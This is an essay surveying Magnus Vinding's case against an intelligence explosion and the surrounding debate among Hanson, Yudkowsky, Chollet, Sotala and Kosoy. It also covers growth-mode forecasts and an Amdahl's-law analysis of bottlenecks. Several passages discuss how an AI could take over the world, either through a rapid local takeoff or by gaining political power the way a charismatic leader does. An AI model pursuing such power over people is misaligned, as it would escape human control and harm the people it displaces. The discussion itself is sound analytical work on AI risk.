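# Magnus Vinding's case against an intelligence explosion

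## The idea of an intelligence explosion and Hanson's objections before 2016

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which machines design better machines, ever faster, until they far exceed human ability. The idea dates from the 1960s and underlies many forecasts about artificial intelligence, both hopeful and fearful. Magnus Vinding, a Danish writer on philosophy, thinks one is unlikely. In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, later revised), he argues that the ability to achieve goals depends on a large set of tools, skills and institutions, and that the thinking power of a single mind is only one part of that set. He therefore thinks that machines that think better than people would probably not cause a sudden explosion in capability or economic growth. The American economist Robin Hanson had raised several of the same doubts years earlier, although he does expect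 explosive economic growth.

### The argument from Good to Muehlhauser and Salamon

The British statistician I. J. Good put the argument in a single paragraph in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

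Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, restated the argument in 2012 in a passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book. In their version, a machine only has to be better than people at designing AI, rather than at everything, as in Good's. They also argue that the machine would have a reason to improve itself, because being more capable would help it reach almost any goal, and that when it does so, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving".

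A loop of this kind need not explode. Suppose that a machine's first redesign of itself makes it 10 percent better at design. If each later redesign yields half the percentage gain of the one before, the machine's total improvement levels off at about 21 percent. If every redesign instead yields 10 percent, and a machine that is 10 percent better also works 10 percent faster, infinitely many redesigns would take only eleven times as long as the first. The outcome depends on how the gains compare with the growing difficulty of finding more of them, and the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow leaves out that comparison.

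The argument also has an unstated premise that intelligence both drives progress and limits it. If something else limits progress, such as the supply of chips or electricity, a cleverer designer soon hits that limit and has to wait. Economists and engineers call an input a bottleneck if it holds back a whole process however much the other inputs improve. Good's conclusion requires human brainpower to be by far the main bottleneck in building better machines, and no other bottleneck to replace it once machines do the thinking.

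### Two events under one name

People use "explosion" for two events that could happen separately. In a local takeoff, or "foom", one AI system or project improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. In a growth explosion, world economic growth rises to many times today's rate, so that the economy doubles in under a year, for example. A local takeoff could begin in a closed laboratory before any change appeared in economic statistics, while a growth explosion could be spread across thousands of firms that trade machines and ideas, with none pulling away from the others. Hanson thinks a local takeoff is unlikely and a growth explosion is likely, but Vinding doubts both. The AI researcher François Chollet published his own critique in 2017, which mainly disputes the self-improvement loop.

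Hanson's fullest description of a local takeoff is in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), and Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds a big innovation in the overall design of its AI software, which quickly leads to several related ones. Within days to months, the AI becomes better at innovating, or at stealing, than everyone else put together, and it takes over the world. Hanson thought this resembled the plot of a super-villain comic book. Outdoing everyone else combined would be hard because the rest of the world also has AIs, and it is also innovating and guarding against theft.

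### Hanson's case against a local takeoff

Hanson debated this at length in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a local takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool Corp. Tools often help to improve other tools, and sometimes they do so in a circle, as when A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve quickly. UberTool has chosen a promising set of tools and plans to improve them in private, round after round, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than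 three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone what computers, the most powerful invention of the century, could do, and he had a skilled team for years. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much. He thought most tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large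 community" of builders and users, rather than just a few key ones.

One laboratory that ran out of money is weak evidence about feedback loops in general, and Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. But anyone who expects a small AI team to succeed still has to explain how its case would differ from Engelbart's.

Large firms run similar loops with far more money. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes at length, gives the best example. Intel designs each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one. Google also uses its own technology to extend itself. Yet by 2010, when Naam was writing, both companies' percentage growth had slowed as they got larger. Company growth is an imperfect measure, since chips can keep improving while sales level off. Still, Intel's chips had been used to design their successors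 for decades without a sudden takeoff.

Hanson explains such results by arguing that innovation comes in many small pieces. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts from devices such as tractors, which can have thousands of parts. Even a spectacular improvement in one part usually does little for the whole, and further improvements to the same part do less and less. Most of the small gains come from the people who build and use things, rather than from research laboratories. A system that contains many such systems should improve more smoothly, and the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. Hanson found support in estimates of world output by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which show fairly steady growth between 1950 and 2003, with no single technology having much effect on it. On this account, a secretive AI project gives up the main source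 of progress, the innovations of people outside the project.

How far a winner pulls ahead also depends on what its rivals can learn from it. During the debate, Hanson listed the factors involved. A lead widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when one win makes the next easier. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. In the most lopsided case, our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread their gains far more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

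These arguments assume that intelligence is something a project could discover how to increase. Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) questions this assumption with a parody about people who worry about a coming theory of "betterness" and think it very important that a nice, generous person discover it first. Hanson says the worry is silly because betterness is mostly a concept about us and what we want, and there is little reason to expect a powerful general theory of it. He then applies the same argument to intelligence. If "more intelligent" only means "better at mental tasks", the phrase may summarize many separate improvements that have no common cause, in which case Good's loop would have nothing in particular to amplify.

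The parody proves less than it seems to, because a better way of learning might help with chess, chemistry and programming alike, while a better cup of tea and a better car have nothing in common. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and believers in a local takeoff cite this as support. Hanson answers in *The Age of Em* that many distinct brain modules contribute to each task. Tasks that share modules would produce correlated scores even if the brain had no single general ability that could be increased.

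By 2016 Hanson had fifteen objections, which he listed in a single paragraph. Some concern AI itself. He argued that in 60 years of research, high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for performance, new architectures were becoming rarer, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Others concern research in general. He wrote that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. If he is right, a small team has no decisive secret to find, and its AI would not gain an outsized advantage from being intelligent. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the sources Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his wording suggests. Muehlhauser, who ranks Hanson among the best-informed critics of a local takeoff, agreed. Hanson's remark about architectures has also held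 up poorly, since the transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017. However, its success owed a great deal to increased computing power, which fits what he said about hardware.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's main answer was that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes the competitor's own structure. In his view, this factor and the way early wins compound explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. One of his later posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book is titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart's tools could save his engineers time but did not change the brains that did the inventing, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code changes the inventor. The same reply works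 against the example of Intel, where faster chips helped human designers without making them smarter.

He also disputed the choice of precedents. He told Hanson that a plan like UberTool's would have to rank with the inventions of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and that even this list was wrong because farming "sets too low a standard". He counted two successful past takeovers of the world, neither of them farming or industry. Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build on their early wins any more than human teams with good tools do.

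Put this way, the disagreement is about quantities, and Yudkowsky later treated it that way. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks what returns an investment in cognition brings, whether a mind can reinvest them to become smarter still, and whether the process then fades or accelerates explosively. He cites the growth of the brain among human ancestors as evidence. Big brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging them unless the benefits of the extra tissue kept outweighing the energy it used. Yudkowsky reads the record as a sign that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving too.

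This is indirect evidence at best. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and larger brains may have become more valuable because there was more culture to learn. Hanson thinks that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. In 2013 nobody could measure the relevant returns, those from AI systems doing AI research, because AI systems did hardly any.

### Why Hanson still expects a growth explosion

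Hanson does expect change to accelerate. He says so in his 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the article by Muehlhauser and Salamon, though he does not address the mechanics of self-improvement there. He writes that humanity's total capacity has always grown, and that its growth has sped up in jumps, from primates to humans to farmers to industry. Faster change, he argues, means that people live to see more powerful successors whose values they dislike. He quotes the article's warning about AI with "descendants" in place of "machines", to show that the fear depends little on whether the successors are artificial, or even on whether their power comes from intelligence. The person who reposted the comment objected that a computer virus could also be called our "child", so the comparison needs an argument that AI resembles descendants in the ways that matter.

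Hanson published his growth forecast in IEEE Spectrum. He divides history into growth modes separated by abrupt transitions. Each mode is a long period in which population or output doubled at roughly constant intervals.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
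| Next mode (forecast) | a week to a month | 60-fold to 250-fold |

The figures in the last row are slightly inconsistent. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks, so Hanson's own multipliers imply somewhat slower growth than he announces. Growth at either rate would still easily count as an explosion. Hanson calculates that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He is less precise about when the transition would come. Counting doublings per era suggests that it is already overdue, while a comparison with the much older era of brain growth suggests a date around 2075. Two well-attested transitions are a very small sample, which Hanson partly concedes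 when he writes that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the ones we see.

The pattern does not explain what could cause another jump, so Hanson uses his point about small pieces to narrow the possibilities. An innovation confined to one sector cannot cause such a jump. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which then made up less than a tenth of the US economy. Human labour goes into everything, and in rich countries wages take about two-thirds of all income, so Hanson looks for machines that can replace workers. He favours whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and then running a computer model that behaves as that brain would. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy only thousands.

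Growth would then speed up for three reasons. First, factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones, which by itself could double or quadruple the growth rate. Second, the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Third, a faster-growing economy would use more computers and invest more in developing them, so computers would improve faster. Hanson stresses that none of this depends on how quickly machines become more intelligent. Plentiful machines of ordinary human ability would be enough, and they could belong to thousands of competing owners, so he can accept a growth explosion and still reject a local takeoff.

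Machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries without any such jump, so he also has to explain why the next step would be different. He pictures human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. Most tasks complement one another, so when machines take over some, the rest become more valuable and people move to them. So far the sea has covered only the lower slopes. If it reached a wide plateau, a small further rise would submerge a huge number of important jobs at once. Emulations would produce such a plateau because their relative strengths would be close to those of the people they copy. Machines with a less human mix of strengths might take over tasks more gradually, and the tasks still left to people could then be bottlenecks for all the others.

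## The 2016 book: the ability to achieve goals comes from many tools

Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* is about what would grow in an intelligence explosion, the same question raised by Hanson's parody about "betterness". Vinding published it as an e-book in August 2016. A 76-page paperback followed in May 2017, and a revised edition in September 2024.

### The argument step by step

Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), summarizes the 2016 text in detail. Sotala, who studies risks from advanced AI, did not think the argument was new, but had not seen anyone put it so compellingly. It has five steps:

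1. Intelligence matters in debates about AI because of what an intelligent system can get done. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Vinding starts from this definition.
2. People achieve goals with tools, in a broad sense of the word. Cognitive tools include the brain's specialized processes for language and for recognizing faces. Vocal cords and hands are anatomical tools, and machines are physical ones. Cultural tools are the ideas and ways of thinking that people learn from each other. Societal tools are the firms and trades that let someone buy a laptop that no single person could build.
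3. Almost every human achievement requires several of these kinds of tools at once.
4. Cognitive ability is therefore only one part of goal-achieving ability, and raising it does not raise the whole in proportion.
5. A machine that outthinks any individual would still be less capable than human society with all its tools. It would gain more by working with that society than by attacking it.

Vinding illustrates the third step in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), where he disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. An intelligent person without arms or legs could not escape from a lion, and could imagine useful tools but not make them. A large brain is not enough in other species either. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans but have built nothing.

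However, an input can be necessary without being a bottleneck. A car needs wheels, but a carmaker with a warehouse full of wheels gains nothing by buying more. If good ideas are the scarcest input, extra cognitive ability could speed up almost everything, even though ideas are useless without factories. The list of tools shows that thinking is not enough by itself, but not how much more thinking would help, which is what the two sides disagree about.

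### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vinding thinks people skip over that question because they use "intelligence" in two senses. One is cognitive ability, meaning what a single mind can do by thinking, which IQ tests partly measure. The other is goal-achieving ability, which includes everything that tools and cooperation add. In 2022 he labeled them "Intelligence 1" and "Intelligence 2". He accuses his opponents of equivocating by defining intelligence as goal-achieving ability, offering evidence about cognitive ability, and then drawing conclusions about goal-achieving ability.

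His main example is *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay by Lukas Gloor published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Vinding (2018) answers it paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. Gloor adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and later writes that almost any agent has a reason to increase its own intelligence, because that would help it reach its goals. Vinding replies that if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, this only means that being better at achieving goals makes one better at achieving goals. If it means cognitive ability, the claim is no longer trivial but may be false, since an agent with limited resources might do better to use them on something else. For example, evolution often favored longer teeth or stronger muscles over better brains.

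The same shift in meaning is easy to find elsewhere. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, an essay on a website about the intelligence explosion, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and then credits it with human dominance over other species. On that definition the claim is close to a truism, but it sounds like a discovery because readers think of brains when they see the word "intelligence".

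Opponents can repair the argument by dropping the ambiguous word and making a claim about cause and effect instead. In the conversation about his views that Vinding responded to in 2017, either Gloor or another researcher, Tobias Baumann, said that the whole point of cognitive ability is to make good use of whatever tools are around, so a cleverer agent gains a bigger advantage as tools improve. Vinding answered that in a more advanced society the agent's rivals would also be more capable, it would have more technology to master, and people would know more about the dangers of AI. Those are reasons to expect a harder contest, but how much harder depends on how quickly the agent learns.

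He also rejects the contrast between intelligence and tools. In his view, mental skills and software are tools too, so it is "tools all the way down". He is willing to be called an "intelligence eliminativist", someone who thinks there is no special thing called intelligence behind the many separate abilities. He compares IQ to a country's gross domestic product, a single number that predicts a lot although countless things go into it. He adds that nobody fears a country's GDP will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level. The comparison explains well how one score can summarize many abilities, but it is weaker as reassurance, because Hanson does expect world output to explode once machines can replace most workers.

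### What cleverness adds

In his best-known illustration, from the 2018 critique, Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster, and power plants would supply no more energy than the day before. People might then improve their machines more quickly, but Vinding argues that physical limits leave many engines and power plants little room to become more efficient. Building more would take energy and equipment that are in limited supply.

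The example is convincing about the first morning but less so about the following twenty years, when billions of brilliant people would be redesigning power plants, mines and factories. Vinding doesn't estimate how much faster they would progress. The thought experiment also improves the quality of minds while keeping their number and speed the same, which leaves out two advantages software has over people. A company can copy a program as often as its computers allow and run it faster on better hardware.

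Vinding does think intelligence matters. When one of the speakers in the 2017 conversation attributed to him the view that inborn differences in intelligence matter little, he denied it and called such differences "clearly consequential in many contexts". He also accepts that the mathematician John von Neumann achieved far more than someone with an average brain could have. But he points out that von Neumann's gifts were not the ones needed to rule the world. Von Neumann reportedly favored bombing the Soviet Union at once, which Vinding does not consider the plan of a master strategist. He writes that Vladimir Putin's or Donald Trump's brain would be a better example of one good at gaining power, if their brains were the main reason they gained it.

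Gloor had argued that there must be a lot of room above ordinary human intelligence, since von Neumann achieved so much with a normal-sized brain. Vinding responds with chess ratings. A beginner is rated about 800, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and some estimates put perfect play at around 3600, so the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Computers took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion. He thinks many other skills may be similar, especially those humans evolved to be good at, such as dealing with other humans.

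A small gap in rating still means a large gap in results. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points lower can expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible move in every position, which limits how well anyone can play. No one has found such a limit in engineering, where new inventions keep adding to what an engineer can do.

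### When machines improve machines

Even if better thinking has limited effects on the world, it could still have a large effect on the machine that does the thinking. Vinding answers this objection with Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design better ones. According to the book's 2024 revision, excerpted as *When Machines Improve Machines*, faster chips let Intel run more detailed simulations, and its design software takes over more of the work from the hundreds of people who work on each chip. Naam calls such an organization a superhuman intelligence because its people and computers together can do what no individual could. Vinding adds that even a company like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it.

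He concludes that the important loop already exists throughout the economy, where people have always used their newest tools to make the next ones. He writes that even if human programmers were the main bottleneck and "a million times as many agents" suddenly went to work on software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. The question of an intelligence explosion then becomes whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

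Some arithmetic helps to judge this claim. It is an illustration and not Vinding's own. Suppose that a share *s* of the work needed for some kind of progress can be sped up *k* times, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

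| Share of the work sped up (*s*) | Total speed-up if *k* = 10 | If *k* = 1,000 | If *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking is half the work (*s* = 0.5), a million-fold increase in thinking speed only doubles the pace of progress. If it is 99 percent of the work (*s* = 0.99), the same increase makes progress a hundred times faster. If the formula applied to all the work behind economic growth, an economy that normally doubles every twenty years would double in ten years with *s* = 0.5 and in about ten weeks with *s* = 0.99. A growth explosion, with a doubling in under a year, would require *s* to be above 0.95, however fast the machines could think.

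Vinding and his opponents can agree that machines will think enormously fast and still disagree about what follows. Even if cognition is a large part of the work, Vinding's argument holds as long as a little over 5 percent of the work stays slow. His opponents have to expect that machines will speed up nearly all of it, including physical work.

Vinding comes close to estimating *s* in the 2018 critique. He asks how much sooner the hardware behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, would have been ready if a team of superhuman brain emulations had worked on it. He answers that the work would have gone "hardly anywhere close to twice as fast", since someone would still have had to dig up the materials, transport them and assemble the machines. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but in the formula it puts *s* below one half for computer hardware.

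Software may be different, because better algorithms can run on existing chips. Vinding replies that much recent progress in machine learning came from hardware becoming fast enough to run old ideas. He adds that research computers often run at full capacity while the researchers sleep, so computing power limits the work. Emulated researchers would also occupy machines that could otherwise run simulations or design programs. This limit is a good reason to doubt that a million extra agents would be a million times as useful. But if some of them found ways to learn more from each experiment, the same computers would produce more progress, and the slow share of the work would shrink.

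The formula's main weakness as a guide to the future is that it holds *s* fixed. Capable machines could design robots to do the mining and building, which would move some of the slow work into the fast share. Vinding expects materials and transport to remain slow because physical processes "can only go so fast". Each process does have a limit, but engineers sometimes replace a slow process with a faster one.

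The arithmetic also weakens the evidence from Intel. With very fast machines, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the total speed-up from 2 to 10, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it from 10 to 100. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. On either view, one would expect decades of steady progress at a company that still needed hundreds of human designers, so Intel's record is little evidence about a company that needs none.

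### Tacit knowledge and a collective takeoff

Some of the work may stay slow partly because nobody has written down how to do it. In a passage from the 2016 edition that Sotala quotes, Vinding writes that the economy depends on unwritten habits and skills far more than people realize. His examples range from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading people's faces. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully explain. Vinding argues that a machine could not deduce most of it from a few principles and would have to learn by trial and error or work with the people who already know.

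Sotala found this compelling but thought that progress in AI was already undermining it. He argued that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI was quickly becoming good at. Computers had already overtaken people at recognizing faces, one of Vinding's examples. DeepMind's software had made power use in Google's data centers 15 percent more efficient, even though engineers had already optimized them heavily. By one rule of thumb, AI systems of that time needed around ten million labeled examples to reach human-level performance. Sotala expected companies to install sensors and reorganize their work to supply the data, as Amazon had done in warehouses whose layout suits an algorithm but makes little sense to a person. Companies would then no longer need much of the old know-how, even if machines never learned it.

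He then described a takeoff that Vinding's argument does not exclude. It builds on the work of J Storrs Hall, who reasoned that a self-improving AI would do best to specialize and buy everything else from the rest of the economy. At first it would trade with people. But to an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, a job that seems to take another such AI an hour would seem to take a human six weeks. So the AIs would come to deal mainly with each other, and might outgrow humanity together although none could do so alone. Hall imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

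Vinding can accept part of this. In a later essay, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he agrees with Hanson that growth spread over many AIs is considerably more likely than growth concentrated in one, but he doubts that it would be fast. Sotala himself noted that the speed advantage applies only to mental work, and that AIs might as well order any manufactured goods they needed from people. One reader commented that slow manufacturing and transport might stretch a takeoff over several decades.

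The AI theorist Kosoy raised a different objection in the comments on Sotala's post, arguing that Vinding makes the machine look weak by comparing a single machine with the whole of society. A society of a million people is far less than a million times as capable as one person, because people communicate slowly and have difficulty coordinating. One AI might therefore surpass all of humanity, especially since it would start with everything humanity has written down. The same reasoning counts against expecting too much from a million cooperating AIs, unless they coordinate much better than people do.

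Kosoy also pointed out that power within a society is very unequal, and named Trump and Putin, whom Vinding had mentioned to show that brilliance like von Neumann's does not bring power. Kosoy argued that a single participant can gain enormous power without replacing society's tools, because other people put those tools at a leader's disposal. An AI with enough charisma and political skill might do the same. This is a serious gap in Vinding's case, because bottlenecks in mining and energy limit how fast an economy can grow, but a politician can take over a country without making its economy grow. In 2018 Vinding wrote that Gloor's reasoning did not support putting the chance of an AI overpowering civilization above, say, one in a thousand, but his own arguments about production do not justify a figure that low.

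By late 2026, Sotala's reply looks strong for work done on computers. AI agents carry out long programming tasks and work in teams, which requires a lot of judgment that no manual contains. Language models acquired this judgment slightly differently than he expected, mainly by learning from ordinary, unlabeled text and then by practicing on tasks that a computer could check. Trial and error has been fast where a program can run thousands of attempts at once, although Vinding thought it would slow machines down.

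Each attempt on an oil rig takes time, and a mistake can be dangerous. AI's abilities have also remained uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe AI as superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Like Vinding, they reject the idea that it advances along a single line. Uneven abilities leave some tasks to people, and those tasks can delay the rest. Sotala's closed economy of AIs has not appeared. Agents pass work to one another, but people own them and choose their goals. The agents also depend on people for repairs. Vinding noted in 2018 that an animal's body heals itself, while a computer relies on technicians and spare parts from all over the world, and that manufacturers had little reason to change this.

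## Chollet's essay, the chimpanzee comparison and how the three sceptics differ, 2017 to 2020

A year after Vinding's book appeared, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and the creator of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, published a shorter and more sweeping case against an intelligence explosion. He titled the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later softened "impossibility" to "implausibility". Vinding recommends the essay in *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017), alongside nearly forty items by Hanson, but adds that he does not agree with everything on the list.

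### Chollet's argument

Chollet objects to treating intelligence as a property of a brain on its own, like the height of a building. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so improving only the brain achieves little. He also thinks that all intelligence is specialized, a human's for being human and an octopus's for being an octopus. In his essay, he doubts that a human brain put into an octopus would last more than a few days. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem in support, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

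The environment also limits what a good brain can do. Chollet imagines a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. In the interview, he says Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many equally clever people never meet such a problem. If brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, but he thinks that in practice they do not.

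On this account, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people. Chollet uses this to argue against the self-improvement loop. No one could build a superhuman AI alone, although billions of people might do it together, using the knowledge of thousands of years. An AI somewhat cleverer than one person would likewise be only one of many contributors to the next AI. Vinding's list of tools leads to much the same conclusion. But the comparison with one person works only while there is one AI, because a company that runs a million copies has something closer to a research community.

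Chollet also points to an existing feedback loop, in which science produces better technology, and technology such as computers and the internet speeds up science. Although this loop has been running for a long time, and the number of scientists and their computing power have grown exponentially, he thinks scientific progress has been roughly linear. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. By Chollet's account, the ratings are flat over time in every discipline. He explains this by saying that the easy discoveries come first and that every improvement exposes another bottleneck. Similarly, a device that used its own acceleration to accelerate further would not reach infinite speed, because air resistance would hold it back.

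Even if Chollet is right about the trend, linear progress can be fast. Suppose that every doubling of research effort brings the same amount of progress. If effort doubles every twenty years, progress is linear. If AI researchers made effort double every year, progress would still be linear but twenty times as fast, until computers or money ran short.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay but disputed its account of the trend in scientific progress. He thought progress had been accelerating because people use its results to make more of it, and he expected this to continue through better tools rather than simulated geniuses. Vinding describes the same loop but estimates that it runs more slowly.

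### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments against an explosion were bad, not that one would happen.

He first disposes of the theorem. It averages over all possible worlds, including those without any pattern to learn, while the real world is full of patterns. His example is an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

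(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for instance, the estimated chance of heads is about two-thirds. The rule doesn't help if the coin is fair, but it can learn any fixed bias. A person is more general still, and soon predicts every flip if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, while the rule only learns that a third of the flips are heads. In the same practical sense, humans solve a broader class of problems than octopuses do, and can even work on the Moon. This answers the theorem completely, though it leaves open how useful an ability more general than ours would be.

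Yudkowsky also rejects judging what clever machines could do from what clever people have done. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his career is little evidence of what a machine with those advantages could do. No human could work out alone how to play Go well enough to beat the world's best players, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. Go is a favorable case because it has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games, but the example still refutes the general claim that nothing can far exceed the best humans.

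He also does not accept that one mind must lose to a civilization. His example is a 1999 chess match in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four strong players. He concludes, as Kosoy does, that people combine their abilities inefficiently.

Chollet wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky disputed this, asking what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster and had computers but could do no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. He thought computers 1,000 times faster would make it at most 5 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier for Vinding's claims, a 50-fold gain means that thinking makes up about 98 percent of the work. Vinding's guess about AlphaZero's hardware implied a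 share of less than half. Both figures rest on guesses, and they concern different jobs, since a researcher can test new software on existing machines but has to wait for new chips.

Chollet's claim that progress is linear is the easiest to attack. He wrote that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around shortages. He broadly agreed that science had not sped up recently, but blamed human bureaucracies. Vinding's case does not depend on progress being linear. He expects technology to keep improving roughly along existing trends, and steady growth of a few percent a year is exponential.

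### The chimpanzee comparison

Throughout the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky tests Chollet's arguments by asking whether they would also have shown that humans could not be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet even the cleverest of them do not build rockets. Yudkowsky describes a chimpanzee as a smaller brain running the previous generation of software, and notes that the two species share 95 percent of their genetic material. If such a modest biological change led from using sticks to landing on the Moon, a further change in the design of minds might lead to an equally large advance.

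Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), calls the comparison deceptive. He grants that human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzgees' and that humans do better on most mental tasks, although chimpanzees have better working memory. In his view, the differences that matter most today are symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Both are steps from zero to one, as when humanity went from having no physics to having some, and from harvesting no energy beyond its food to running power plants. He argues that an AI could improve the physics and build more power plants, but could not repeat either step.

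He also appeals to language in rejecting the idea that AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. People already know physical laws and economic principles that would apply to any future machine. Naam, whom Vinding quotes again, says that one could calculate how much computing a machine the size of the solar system would do over the lifetime of its star. No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about human politics. But people could know a machine's limits without knowing what it will do within them, just as a chess beginner can know the rules without being able to predict a grandmaster's moves.

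Vinding's best evidence is that the great changes came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, between early humans and modern ones, as culture accumulated. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this in *The Secret of Our Success*, which Vinding recommends. European explorers died in places where hunter-gatherers knew how to live, and some isolated societies lost the ability to make boats after their populations shrank. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a society a "collective brain", whose inventiveness depends on how many people exchange ideas and how accurately they pass them on. Readers discuss Henrich's book under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post prompted by Yudkowsky's reply. The post adds that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards but do not dominate them, so human dominance does not reflect a general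 rule that the cleverest animal wins.

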